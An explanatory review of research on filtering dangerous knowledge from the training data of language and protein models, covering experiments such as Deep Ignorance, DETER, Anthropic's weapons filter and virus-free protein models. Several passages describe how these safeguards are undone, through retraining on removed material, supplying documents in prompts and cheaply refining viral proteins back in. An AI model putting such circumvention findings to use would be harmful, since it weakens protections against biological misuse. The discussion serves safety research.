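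A clinic could probably use a token-filtered model to pick out the medical messages in its inbox, but using it to sort those messages between a neurologist and an infectious disease specialist would be less wise.

The same weakness would matter for dangerous knowledge. Suppose a developer removes text about dangerous viruses and wants the model to explain how to store samples safely, but to refuse questions about making a virus spread more easily. Both kinds of question are about the removed subject, so the model can't choose the right response just by recognizing the subject. Rathi and Radford similarly conclude that filtering does not allow fine-grained control when a developer has removed several subjects and wants the model to treat them differently.

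This evidence is weaker than the rest because the neurology test covered only the smallest models, which have 61 million parameters. Small models also did worse at telling medical from non-medical text, but that gap closed in larger models. The gap on the neurology test might close too, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Unfamiliar words and familiar words

These results seem to conflict with the toxicity experiments, in which Longpre, Li and their colleagues found that models were worse at recognizing toxic text when they had been trained on less of it. Rathi and Radford argue that the two tasks are different. To recognize medical text, a model trained without it only has to detect words it was not trained on. That method doesn't work for insults made of ordinary words.

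Compare these two invented sentences:

- "The patient's dyspnea eased after intravenous furosemide."
- "People like you should go back where you came from."

A model trained with token removal would have had almost no exposure to the words "furosemide" and "dyspnea". A sentence saying that furosemide relieved someone's dyspnea, or breathlessness, would therefore stand out even though the model couldn't explain it. A hostile sentence containing "go back where you came from" can consist entirely of common words, and the phrase itself is common and could appear in directions for a hiking trail. To recognize the hostility, a model has to know how people use the phrase against immigrants and minorities. A toxicity filter removes some of the examples that would teach it this.

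The same account explains the trouble with neurology and infectious disease. If both are full of unfamiliar words, a model can't use unfamiliarity to tell them apart. The account also fits the mistake about colds. "Cold" is an ordinary word with a medical meaning that the filtered models had mostly missed, so they didn't treat it as unfamiliar and answered as if the question were about the weather.

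It might also explain why document filtering and token removal had such different effects on refusals. Document filtering leaves scattered medical words in more than half the collection. A model trained on what remains may learn too little medicine to recognize the subject from its content, but see medical words often enough that they don't stand out as unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford did not test this explanation, and the better result with the refusal marker suggests it is incomplete.

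Separate research on what models know about famous names makes the account more plausible. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some internal features that were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

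Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while the smaller model's chat version answered questions. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature instead, the model invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. They had found the features in the model before its chat training, so chat training seems to have made use of a signal that was already there.

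Refusal training on a filtered model might rely on a similar signal. But the comparison is loose, because the experiment tested individual names that a model happened not to know rather than a whole subject that a developer had removed. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model.

The explanation based on familiar and unfamiliar words therefore remains a conjecture, and one result from Longpre and colleagues counts against it. Filtering did far more damage on DynaHate, whose examples are deliberately difficult, than on ToxiGen, whose hostility is subtle. If ordinary words were the main difficulty, the damage should have been greatest on ToxiGen, so the difficulty of the examples may matter more than their vocabulary.

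A direct test would be to present health complaints in everyday language, such as "my chest feels tight when I climb the stairs", to a model trained without medical text. If the model recognizes medical subjects by their unfamiliar words, it should recognize these complaints less often than ones that use technical terms. Researchers could also remove toxic text and medical text from the same collection and use the same probes to compare how much recognition of each is lost. The existing experiments differed in their data, models and measures of recognition, any of which might account for part of the disagreement.

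### Knowledge and behavior

A similar contrast appears in what filtered models can produce. Bengio and colleagues observe that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when it targets a broad domain of knowledge than narrower behaviors, but they don't explain why.

*Deep Ignorance* offers a speculative explanation for why filtering may work better on scientific knowledge than on tendencies such as writing toxic text. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents leaves the model without the facts. Writing toxic text doesn't depend on precise facts. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, but it can't work out the correct dose of furosemide that way.

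Removing medicine from the training data brought exam scores down to the level of guessing, while the strictest toxicity filter only halved the share of harmless prompts that led to toxic text. *Deep Ignorance* also tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for harmful content in general. These models could still produce the unwanted behavior when a prompt included several examples of it, which suggests that the filter had not removed the underlying ability.

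If this is right, having distinct facts and vocabulary may make a subject both easier to remove from training data and easier for the model to recognize as missing. A filter can take out most of the facts and vocabulary of medicine, so medical text then looks unfamiliar to the model, whereas toxicity has few facts or words of its own. Filtering would then do the least harm to recognition where it is most useful for safety, at least when a developer only needs the model to recognize the subject as a whole.

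Many subjects fall in between. Hacking, for example, is a body of knowledge but overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Bengio and colleagues cite two sources as evidence for narrower behaviors. One is the 4chan experiment, but the other is about models trained on biological data, where the concern is closer to knowledge than to behavior.

Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through a filter, and they call for experiments on models with more than seven billion parameters. The subject would also be less unfamiliar to such a model. The model might then understand the subject well enough to recognize it, as an unfiltered model does. Or it might be like the document-filtered models, which had seen enough of the subject that its words were no longer unfamiliar, but not enough to learn what they meant.

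## Can a filtered model reason about the missing material once it is supplied?

In the main experiment on this question, models trained without one branch of biology answered questions about it nearly as well as an unfiltered model when given the relevant passage. Without the passage, they did little better than guessing. Filtering removed the facts but left the models able to use text about the subject. Two studies that retrained filtered models got very different results, so it is less clear how long such a gap lasts.

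### Removing a branch of biology

The experiment comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a joint study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included many more scientific papers and practice questions. They filtered out background knowledge that is relevant to biological weapons but harmless in itself, so that they could study the effects without handling dangerous information.

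The team used another AI model to list about 6,000 technical terms from papers on the subject. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, without a classifier check. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stretch of training. The weak filter did the same to the pretraining documents, but used a classifier in the final stretch and removed only 4.96% there. The team replaced the documents removed from the final stretch with others that contained listed terms but that the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science about the same. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones repeated a little text.

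### Testing what the models knew

The team tested knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, so a model can score well without knowing any biology. The team made two harder versions to address this. For one, they showed three other AI models the answer options without the questions, and dropped the 405 questions that all three still got right. For the other, they hid the options from the model being tested, calculated the probability it assigned to each, and counted the most probable one as its choice.

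| Test | Guessing | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed subject, multiple choice | 25% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Removed subject, options hidden | 25% | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 25% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | – | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The strong filter removed all the knowledge the test could detect when the answer options were hidden. On multiple choice, it removed only about 40% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The remaining advantage may come from leftover knowledge, or from clues in the answers that the team failed to eliminate. Scores on the general tests barely changed, though the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

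The unfiltered model had limited knowledge too. It scored only 11 points above chance with the options hidden, so the drop to chance after filtering was small. The team stopped training once their model got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, and they describe it as uncompetitive with other open models of its size. A stronger model would start further above chance, and filtering might not bring it all the way down.

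A filter might also lower scores by removing practice questions, leaving a model unfamiliar with the test's format. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 100,000 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained the listed terms. Both models gained about two points on the removed subject, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap.

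### The open-book test

The team then tested whether the filtered models could use information they had never learned. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of papers on the removed subject. Each question was supposed to have one correct answer that an expert would know without the abstract. A non-expert should find the question hard to answer without the abstract, but trivial after reading it.

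The model saw only the question in the closed-book version, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version. The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version and much better on the open-book version, though still slightly below the unfiltered model. EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a model may perform best when it can combine a passage with knowledge it already has.

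This is evidence against the most worrying kind of blind spot, in which a model cannot reason about a subject at all because the subject was missing from its training data. The filtered models had learned to read scientific English from other subjects, and that skill carried over to the missing one.

The test was easy, however, because the team designed the questions to be trivial for a reader with the abstract. Finding an answer stated in a text takes less understanding than drawing a conclusion from the text. Suppose an abstract reports that a treatment killed 95% of the mites in beehives, but only in hives with no developing young. A model that knows nothing about bees could easily say what share of the mites died. If a beekeeper asked whether to use the treatment in June, the model would also have to know that hives are full of developing young in June, which the abstract doesn't mention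 because its authors assume that readers know it.

Missing background probably harms a model's answers most on questions like the beekeeper's. The small shortfall on the open-book test may be a mild sign of this. A better test would have the models find a mistake in an abstract or reconcile two papers that disagree.

The team also supplied the right passage every time. EleutherAI compares this to a perfect search tool that never returns misleading or contradictory results. A real assistant would have to identify when it needs to look something up, choose the search terms and judge the results. The first step may be the hardest for a filtered model. Rathi and Radford's models gave confident nonsense when asked about colds and botulism, and a model that answers like that is unlikely to look for a document.

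### Losing the facts or losing the ability to use them

Circuit breaking, a different safeguard, interferes with a model's use of supplied material more than filtering does. It is a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activations when the unwanted subject comes up. After this training, the filtered models could no longer answer the open-book questions reliably, even though the answers were in the text.

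Circuit breaking on its own is easy to undo. Retraining an unfiltered model protected in this way on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly restored its knowledge of the subject. Filtered models retrained on the same articles learned nothing about the subject. Circuit breaking had apparently blocked the model from using facts it still held. Filtering had kept the facts out of the model, which could still use any it was given.

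| | Facts in the model | Using a supplied passage | After retraining on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Mostly missing | Nearly normal | Facts still missing |
| Circuit breaking alone | Present but blocked | Not reported separately | Facts return |
| Both | Mostly missing | Badly impaired | Not reported |

Filtering restricts legitimate users less than circuit breaking does. A vaccine researcher could paste a paper into a filtered model and get useful help with it, whereas a model with circuit breaking might fail on the same paper. A developer could also give only trusted users access to the removed documents, which they could then use with the filtered model.

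The same result is a weakness for safety, because a malicious user can supply documents too. All of the safeguards failed when the team both retrained a model on the subject and gave it the relevant passage.

### How long does the gap last?

The team also retrained the filtered models on 24,453 papers about the removed subject, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens. WMDP-Bio's questions draw on the same body of papers, so this was close to training on the test's source material. Scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered baseline.

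The University of Oxford (2025) wrote in its announcement of the study that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". That is too strong, since the models improved with retraining and could use information supplied in a prompt. The conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (2026) is more careful, acknowledging that 300 million tokens is not very much and that someone able to retrain a model briefly could probably afford to continue. The team expected good data to be the bottleneck. Building the WMDP datasets and tests, which also cover other subjects, cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

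If filtering makes it hard to retrain a model on the missing material for malicious purposes, it also makes it hard to do so for legitimate ones. If a vaccine company fine-tuned a filtered model on its own papers, the model might still have less knowledge of the subject than an unfiltered one. If the finding holds generally, developers can't count on users to fill in what a filter removed.

### A gap that closed almost at once

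Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* (November 2026) seems to contradict this. They removed medicine from the training data of models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, then retrained them on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. They counted how many tokens each filtered model needed before it could predict new medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

The largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The biology models in *Deep Ignorance* trained on about 3,000 times as much text without catching up.

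Much of the contrast probably comes from what the two studies measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers without learning much medicine. Papers have a standard structure and many stock phrases, and a model can pick these up quickly. The filtered models also had little to make up. Glarou and Jaggi measured prediction error as a loss, where a difference of d means that one model gives the correct next token eᵈ times as much probability as the other, on average. Before retraining, the largest filtered model's loss on medical papers was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's:

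e^0.21 ≈ 1.23

The unfiltered model gave the correct token about 23% more probability. The filtered model caught up after training on 100,000 tokens of PubMed papers, but the unfiltered model received no such training and would presumably have improved with it too.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested models of up to 521 million parameters on questions, as soon as each had caught up on predicting medical papers. The loss is higher when a model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The table shows how much higher the loss was for the filtered 521-million-parameter model than for the unfiltered one.

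| Gap in loss | Before retraining | Once it predicted medical papers equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting medical papers | 0.23 | 0 |
| Answering medical questions | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Answering biology questions | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Answering other questions | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The model had closed the gap in predicting papers, but not the gap in answering medical questions. A gap of 1.54 means that the unfiltered model gives each token of a correct answer about 4.7 times as much probability. The medical gap widened slightly, but the model also got worse at biology and other questions, so the widening doesn't mean that the papers made it forget medicine. Training on papers may have made it less used to answering questions.

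The two studies therefore agree more than they appear to from their headline numbers. In both, filtered models still answered questions about the removed subject worse than unfiltered models did after retraining. But Glarou and Jaggi measured this after only about 120,000 tokens of retraining, so their result can't show whether the gap in medical knowledge would last through hundreds of millions of tokens.

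Model size doesn't seem to explain the contrast. The *Deep Ignorance* models were about seven times larger than Glarou and Jaggi's largest, but within *DETER*, larger models caught up slightly faster, with the smallest needing 130,000 tokens and the largest 100,000. The *Deep Ignorance* models' longer pretraining doesn't fully explain it either. Their retraining amounted to about 0.06% of their pretraining tokens, compared with 0.0005% for Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, a more than hundredfold difference.

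The subjects removed might matter too. Medicine overlaps with a lot of everyday writing, and Glarou and Jaggi deliberately kept some health-related texts, including those on veterinary care, which give a model a head start on human medicine. The biology that *Deep Ignorance* removed is more specialized. Since EleutherAI has published its models, other researchers could partly answer the question by measuring how quickly the models learn to predict papers on the removed subject.

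Question scores don't measure only knowledge, either. In a separate experiment, the *Deep Ignorance* team trained filtered models on papers that another AI model had rewritten to contain false information. Scores on the removed subject often rose, though the team had expected them to fall. Since false papers shouldn't teach correct facts, the team suspects that the models became more familiar with biological language and so got better at exploiting clues in the questions. Some of the improvement after retraining on real papers could have the same cause, in which case the models learned even less than their scores suggest.

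### Making the gap harder to close

Glarou and Jaggi mainly wanted to make missing knowledge harder to learn. In a method they call suppression, they followed every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data with one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed medical documents.

The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to match the unfiltered model on medical papers, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from about threefold in the smallest model. A model trained with token filtering needed 230,000 tokens. A model treated with RMU, which removes knowledge after pretraining, needed only 150,000, even though Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to an already filtered model.

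Suppression also deepened the blind spot. Before any retraining, the largest model's gap on medical questions was 4.09, more than three times the gap with filtering alone. Most of the damage stayed within medicine, but the gap also grew by 0.15 in biology and 0.13 on other questions.

Glarou and Jaggi did not run an open-book test, and the good open-book result for filtered models may not apply to suppressed ones. Suppression trains the model to assign low probability to medical text, while filtering only leaves that text out of training. Suppression might therefore make the model worse at reading a medical abstract as well as at recalling medical facts.

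Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi describe the amounts in their experiments as small in absolute terms, and present suppression as a way to make the subject harder to learn rather than to prevent a model from learning it.

### O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, concluded that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe. He worried that the paper had given "a too rosy picture" and that companies might treat filtering as a robust solution. He thought the paper should have emphasized more how filtering fails.

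The paper had already reported that users could supply the missing information through a prompt or retraining. O'Brien later changed his mind about how much this mattered, though no new experiment prompted the change. In 2025 the team had argued that a model with a search tool would offer an attacker only limited help, since the attacker could use the same tool and read the documents directly. By autumn 2026, O'Brien considered this a mistake that came from thinking of AI as a chatbot. He knows how to code, but AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him enormously. By the same reasoning, an agent could help someone who already has the documents by doing the work described in them.

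Some readers doubted that many companies rely so heavily on filtering. O'Brien cited Moonshot, whose announcement about limiting its model's hacking ability made headlines although the company's own tests showed a modest reduction.

The open-book result reassures legitimate users but worries O'Brien, because the filtered model could still use dangerous material when someone supplied it. He wants developers to invest in methods that stop an open-weight model from learning a dangerous subject or reasoning about supplied material on it, which he regards as an unsolved scientific problem. A model built this way would have a much more serious blind spot than a filtered one. It couldn't help a vaccine researcher with a paper on the blocked subject, and fine-tuning wouldn't fix that.

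### Could a model work out what was removed?

Another objection is that a capable model might not need the documents. People originally worked out the removed knowledge from more basic science, so a model that knows that science could in principle do the same.

As a harmless example, suppose a filter removes every text about making soap but leaves textbooks that explain how strong alkalis break down fats, and how molecules with one oily end and one watery end lift grease into water. A good chemistry student could probably work out from those textbooks how to make soap. To prevent a model from doing the same, a developer would have to remove much of chemistry from the training data or weaken the model's general reasoning, and either would make the model less useful.

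If this is right, filtering becomes less effective as models improve, but it also creates fewer blind spots. A model that can reconstruct a dangerous method can presumably also recognize the danger and explain it to a safety officer.

The usual reply is that there is little evidence for this. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, has reported that removing only the information directly related to chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on what models could do in those areas. The models may have reconstructed the missing information, but the filter may also have missed some of it, or harmless documents may have contained the same facts. Wei gave no figures that would help distinguish these explanations. Others answer that a good argument counts as evidence even without an experiment. That is fair, but such an argument doesn't show how capable a model would have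 to be to reconstruct the information.

The *Deep Ignorance* results don't answer the question either. The filtered models kept most of their general knowledge and still scored at chance on the hardest test, so they evidently didn't reconstruct what was missing. But they had no opportunity to do so, because the team measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without letting it reason step by step first. The models were also small, lightly trained and much less capable than the ones people now use.

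A filtered model should be better at reconstructing general principles than experimental results. It might derive a principle from related ones, but it can't deduce which of two vaccines did better in a particular trial, and much of biology consists of results like this. To test this, researchers could let a strong filtered model reason at length, then compare its answers on principles with its answers on experimental findings. If it recovered only the principles, its remaining blind spots would mostly be facts that it could look up if it recognized that it needed to.

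## How much useful knowledge is lost with the dangerous knowledge?

Removing dangerous text has so far had little effect on language models' scores on general science tests, but these tests would mostly not detect a loss of knowledge in the specialties closest to the removed text. Such a loss is easier to see in AI models of DNA and proteins, because some developers leave viruses out of the training data. Models trained without viruses do worse on viral proteins, including at tasks that matter for vaccine research, but about as well on other proteins.

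### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while keeping ordinary science. They compared six ways of detecting the unwanted text. The method that needed the least computation searched for names on a list, and the one that needed the most used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model.

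The team had no labeled documents for testing these methods, so they had Sonnet write some. The harmless documents were Sonnet's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers to weapons-related questions from a version of Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests. Sonnet, given written rules about what counts as harmful, sorted these documents best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A much smaller model the team fine-tuned on labeled examples scored 0.94.

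Running Sonnet over the whole training collection would have cost too much, so the team scanned it with the small model, and also tried adding either the list of names or a second check by Sonnet. They pretrained new models on the filtered data. The list didn't consistently help. With Sonnet's check added, the new models did slightly better on weapons-related questions than a model trained on unfiltered data, although the filter was meant to make them do worse. Chen and colleagues suspected that the AI-written test documents were too different from real training documents. They chose the small model alone.

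Their main result comes from WMDP, the set of multiple-choice questions that the *Deep Ignorance* team also used. Guessing gets 25% right. The model trained on unfiltered data scored 33.7% and the one trained on filtered data scored 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of each score above guessing:

Unfiltered: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above guessing

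Filtered: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above guessing

Share kept: 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67, so the filter removed about 33%

Subtracting the guessing rate is reasonable, since a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing. But the 33% reduction corresponds to a drop of 2.9 percentage points, or about 29 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions. Each score also has a margin of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could easily be five or six percentage points higher or lower than 33%.

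The team tested harmless abilities on all of MMLU, on its chemistry and biology questions separately, and on mathematics, computer code and prose. None of these abilities declined significantly at the filtering threshold they chose. When they filtered too aggressively, performance dropped mainly on the chemistry and biology questions.

This is encouraging, but the natural science questions cover the general content of school and college courses, so a model could lose a good deal of toxicology and still do well on them. Chen and colleagues did not test specialties such as poison treatment or vaccine production, where a filter for weapons knowledge is most likely to remove something useful. They also appear to have picked the threshold using the same tests they report success on, so the trade-off might look slightly worse on new tests.

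### Wei's doubts and O'Brien's reply

Anthropic later decided that filtering wasn't the right way to prevent people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. In a 2026 post on X explaining the decision, Jerry Wei reported that narrow filtering had small effects and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought that more research might have improved the results, but that success would probably have required removing a very broad set of biology and chemistry knowledge. This would have made the models much less useful for science, and it wasn't clear to the company that the reduction in risk was worth it.

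Wei expected filtering to matter less as models increasingly use tools to do their own research, but suggested that it might still suit subjects with few legitimate uses. Anthropic preferred classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and that it can update when someone finds a way around them.

This account and Chen and colleagues' could describe much the same effect, though they seem to contradict each other. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model did poorly on the questions to begin with. Suppose a much stronger model scored 85% on the same questions, which is 60 points above guessing. If a filter removed a third of that advantage, the model would still score 65%, nearly twice the score of Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model. A developer who needs the model to be truly unhelpful on dangerous topics would have to filter far more, and the model would then lose some of the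 natural science knowledge that the milder filter spared.

Kyle O'Brien replied that the field needs more evidence before turning for or against filtering. O'Brien asked for several details that Wei had not given:

- how much neighboring knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability
- whether the filter was a simple word list or had several stages
- whether the tests resembled textbook questions or realistic tasks designed by experts
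- whether Anthropic had run these experiments at all or had extrapolated from simpler ones

O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had used to replace the removed documents. In the *Deep Ignorance* project, replacing them with repeated general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Chen and colleagues also kept the amount of data constant, but they drew the replacements from a larger pool of documents, with no stated preference for biology. Choosing biology documents might therefore have let them filter more aggressively before the model's knowledge of natural science suffered.

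However, replacement can restore only what the added documents contain. General biology texts can preserve a model's knowledge of genetics or cell structure, but not specialist knowledge that appears mainly in the removed documents. O'Brien accepted a similar limit, suggesting that a filtered model might be useful up to the first year of a doctorate. For the few scientists who need more, a developer could continue training a second copy on the removed documents and offer it only to registered users.

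O'Brien's evidence comes from models with about seven billion parameters and Wei's comes from unpublished work, so neither settles how much biology knowledge a leading model would have to lose. O'Brien and Wei also judged filtering by different standards. Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude, so it can compare filtering with other safeguards. O'Brien was mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose users can remove other safeguards. A developer of such a model might accept a larger loss of useful knowledge.

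### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from other knowledge in text, but easier to separate in biological databases. These databases label each sequence with the organism it came from, so a developer can remove all viral sequences without judging the content of each one.

Evo 2 is a DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters, trained to predict the next letter in genomes from across the living world. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they left viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, out of the training data so that an openly shared model wouldn't help people design or manipulate dangerous human viruses. They kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

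Brixi and colleagues then checked that the omission had worked. Evo 2's predictions of how mutations affect a protein usually agree to some extent with laboratory measurements. For proteins from viruses that infect humans, they found no correlation. When they gave the model part of a human viral protein's sequence and had it write the rest, its output was essentially random. They warned that further training could undo the safeguard.

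ESM3-open is a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and models like this one learn by filling in hidden amino acids. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed training data related to viruses, as well as some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what proteins do.

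ESM3-open can still recognize viral proteins, even though they were left out of its training data. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes fitted to its activations could separate human viral proteins from those of cellular organisms. This matches the results for medical text, which filtered models could recognize but not explain. The finding suggests that a filtered model might still help companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. The model would also need to tell dangerous viral proteins from harmless ones, which the experiment did not test.

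The same study shows that training a model on viral proteins doesn't necessarily make it good at predicting them. In the database behind the ESM models, clusters of similar cellular proteins outnumber viral ones by about 119 to 1. Bigot and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of amino acids a model is choosing between at each hidden position, so random guessing would give 20. For one model whose training data included viruses, the median was 3.2 for cellular proteins and 15.3 for viral ones. Cellular proteins that were not in its training data scored 5.3, so lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Viral proteins also evolve under different pressures, such as high mutation rates and dependence on a host.

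A virus filter therefore removes an ability that was often already weak. Researchers would need matching models trained with and without viral data to measure how much the filter itself reduces performance, and no such models exist for Evo 2.

### Protein models trained with and without viruses

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026, makes this comparison. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations trained protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models used the design of ESM-2, an earlier member of the ESM family. The researchers trained each model on about 315 billion tokens drawn from a collection of almost 50 million protein sequences.

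They compared an unfiltered collection with four filtered ones, each of which removed everything that the narrower filters did:

| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of collection |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses from families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Viruses from families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

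The team then tested the models on three tasks. First, the models filled in hidden amino acids. Second, they ranked mutations by how much each would affect a protein, and the team compared the ranking with laboratory results. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were in the same order, and 0 would mean they had no relationship. Third, the team used the models' internal activity to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

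The next table shows how models trained without any viruses differed on viral proteins from unfiltered models of the same size. A higher loss means worse predictions of hidden amino acids.

| Parameters | Change in loss | Change in correlation with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
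| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

At 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model gives the correct viral amino acid about 19% more probability than the filtered model does (e^0.173 ≈ 1.19). Filtering made only the two largest models significantly worse at ranking mutations. Predictions of how viral proteins fold also worsened more in larger models, with precision falling by 2.8 percentage points in the largest.

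The loss grows with model size because the unfiltered models improve faster. From the smallest size to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones. A virus researcher using the filtered models would have gotten only about 36% of the improvement from the larger size, while a researcher studying non-viral proteins would have gotten 99%.

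The damage was also very uneven across viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss in the largest model. That model's correlation on retrovirus mutations fell by 0.342, compared with 0.018 for influenza's family. The filter did little harm to influenza predictions, probably because the unfiltered model was already poor at them. Bigot and colleagues found a similar pattern in other protein models, which became much better at retroviruses as they got larger but stayed poor at influenza's family. The researchers suggest that retroviruses are easier because many of their proteins have counterparts in cellular organisms.

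The team trained each model only once, so exactly how much the gap on viral proteins grows with model size is uncertain. They also stopped after 150,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The gap was still widening then, so longer training would probably have made it larger.

### What happened to neighboring proteins

Removing all viruses from the training data changed the loss on non-viral proteins only slightly, by no more than 0.008 at any model size. The two largest models became slightly better at predicting how non-viral proteins fold. Also removing proteins from other organisms that resemble viral ones raised the largest model's loss on viral proteins by another 0.086, while the average loss on non-viral proteins barely changed.

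That average could hide damage to the nearest neighbors. The widest filter removed about 1.93 million proteins that aren't viral but resemble viral ones, which is 3.9% of all the non-viral sequences. Suppose the loss on such proteins rose by 0.16, as it did on viral proteins in the 650-million-parameter model under the same filter. If they made up the same share of the test, the non-viral average would rise by only:

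0.039 × 0.16 ≈ 0.006

This is within the range the team reported as nearly unchanged. A separate score for these proteins would show whether the filter hurt the model's performance on them. General science tests for language models have the same weakness, because a large loss in a small specialty hardly changes the average for a broad subject.

The team looked separately at neighboring viruses. When they removed only the families that infect humans or eukaryotes, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families. Its performance on the remaining viruses was about the same, except for some families with too few test sequences for a reliable estimate. A narrow filter can therefore preserve knowledge of neighboring viruses, but the model couldn't make up for a missing family by learning from related ones.

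*Deep Ignorance* and *DETER* found that removing one subject from training text slightly weakened a model's general knowledge or its knowledge of biology. Documents often cover several subjects, so removing a page about a virus may also remove an explanation of how cells copy DNA. Protein sequences carry no such extra material, which may be why removing them did so little damage to the model's other abilities.

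### Putting the viruses back

The team retrained the filtered models on the viral proteins it had left out. At every model size, average performance on both viral amino acids and viral mutations reached the level of the unfiltered models. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a specialized AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. The sequences are public, so a laboratory that knows how to train models could do the same.

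The repair, which retrained the models only on viral proteins, made the 650-million-parameter model slightly worse on other proteins. Its loss on them rose by 0.011 to 0.026, a larger change than filtering had caused. Mixing non-viral proteins into the retraining data might have prevented this.

This looks very different from *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered language models did not catch up when retrained on 305 million tokens of scientific papers. The amount of retraining may explain part of the difference. The largest protein model needed about 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.25% to 0.4% of its pretraining tokens, compared with 0.06% for the language models. The protein model was also retrained on the same task it was tested on, while the language models were retrained on papers and tested with exam questions, which is less direct preparation.

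A laboratory can recover some ability to predict the effects of viral mutations, even without viral data. The team fine-tuned the largest models only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. The correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214 in the model trained without viral proteins or similar ones. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, and its correlation remained 0.091 higher.

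### What virus researchers could lose

Predicting the effects of mutations is the clearest example of legitimate work that excluding data could hinder. Vaccine designers want to know which mutations would make a viral protein more stable and which might let a virus escape the antibodies a vaccine triggers. Antiviral researchers want to know which mutations could make a virus resistant to a drug. The same predictions can also be used to cause harm, so a developer can't keep only the beneficial use by choosing training sequences more carefully.

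The correlations measure part of this loss, but no published study appears to have measured how it affects vaccine or antiviral research. A study could, for instance, have laboratories work on the same design problem with filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. The practical loss may be modest where models were already unreliable, as with influenza, but it could grow if models become good enough at viruses for laboratories to depend on them.

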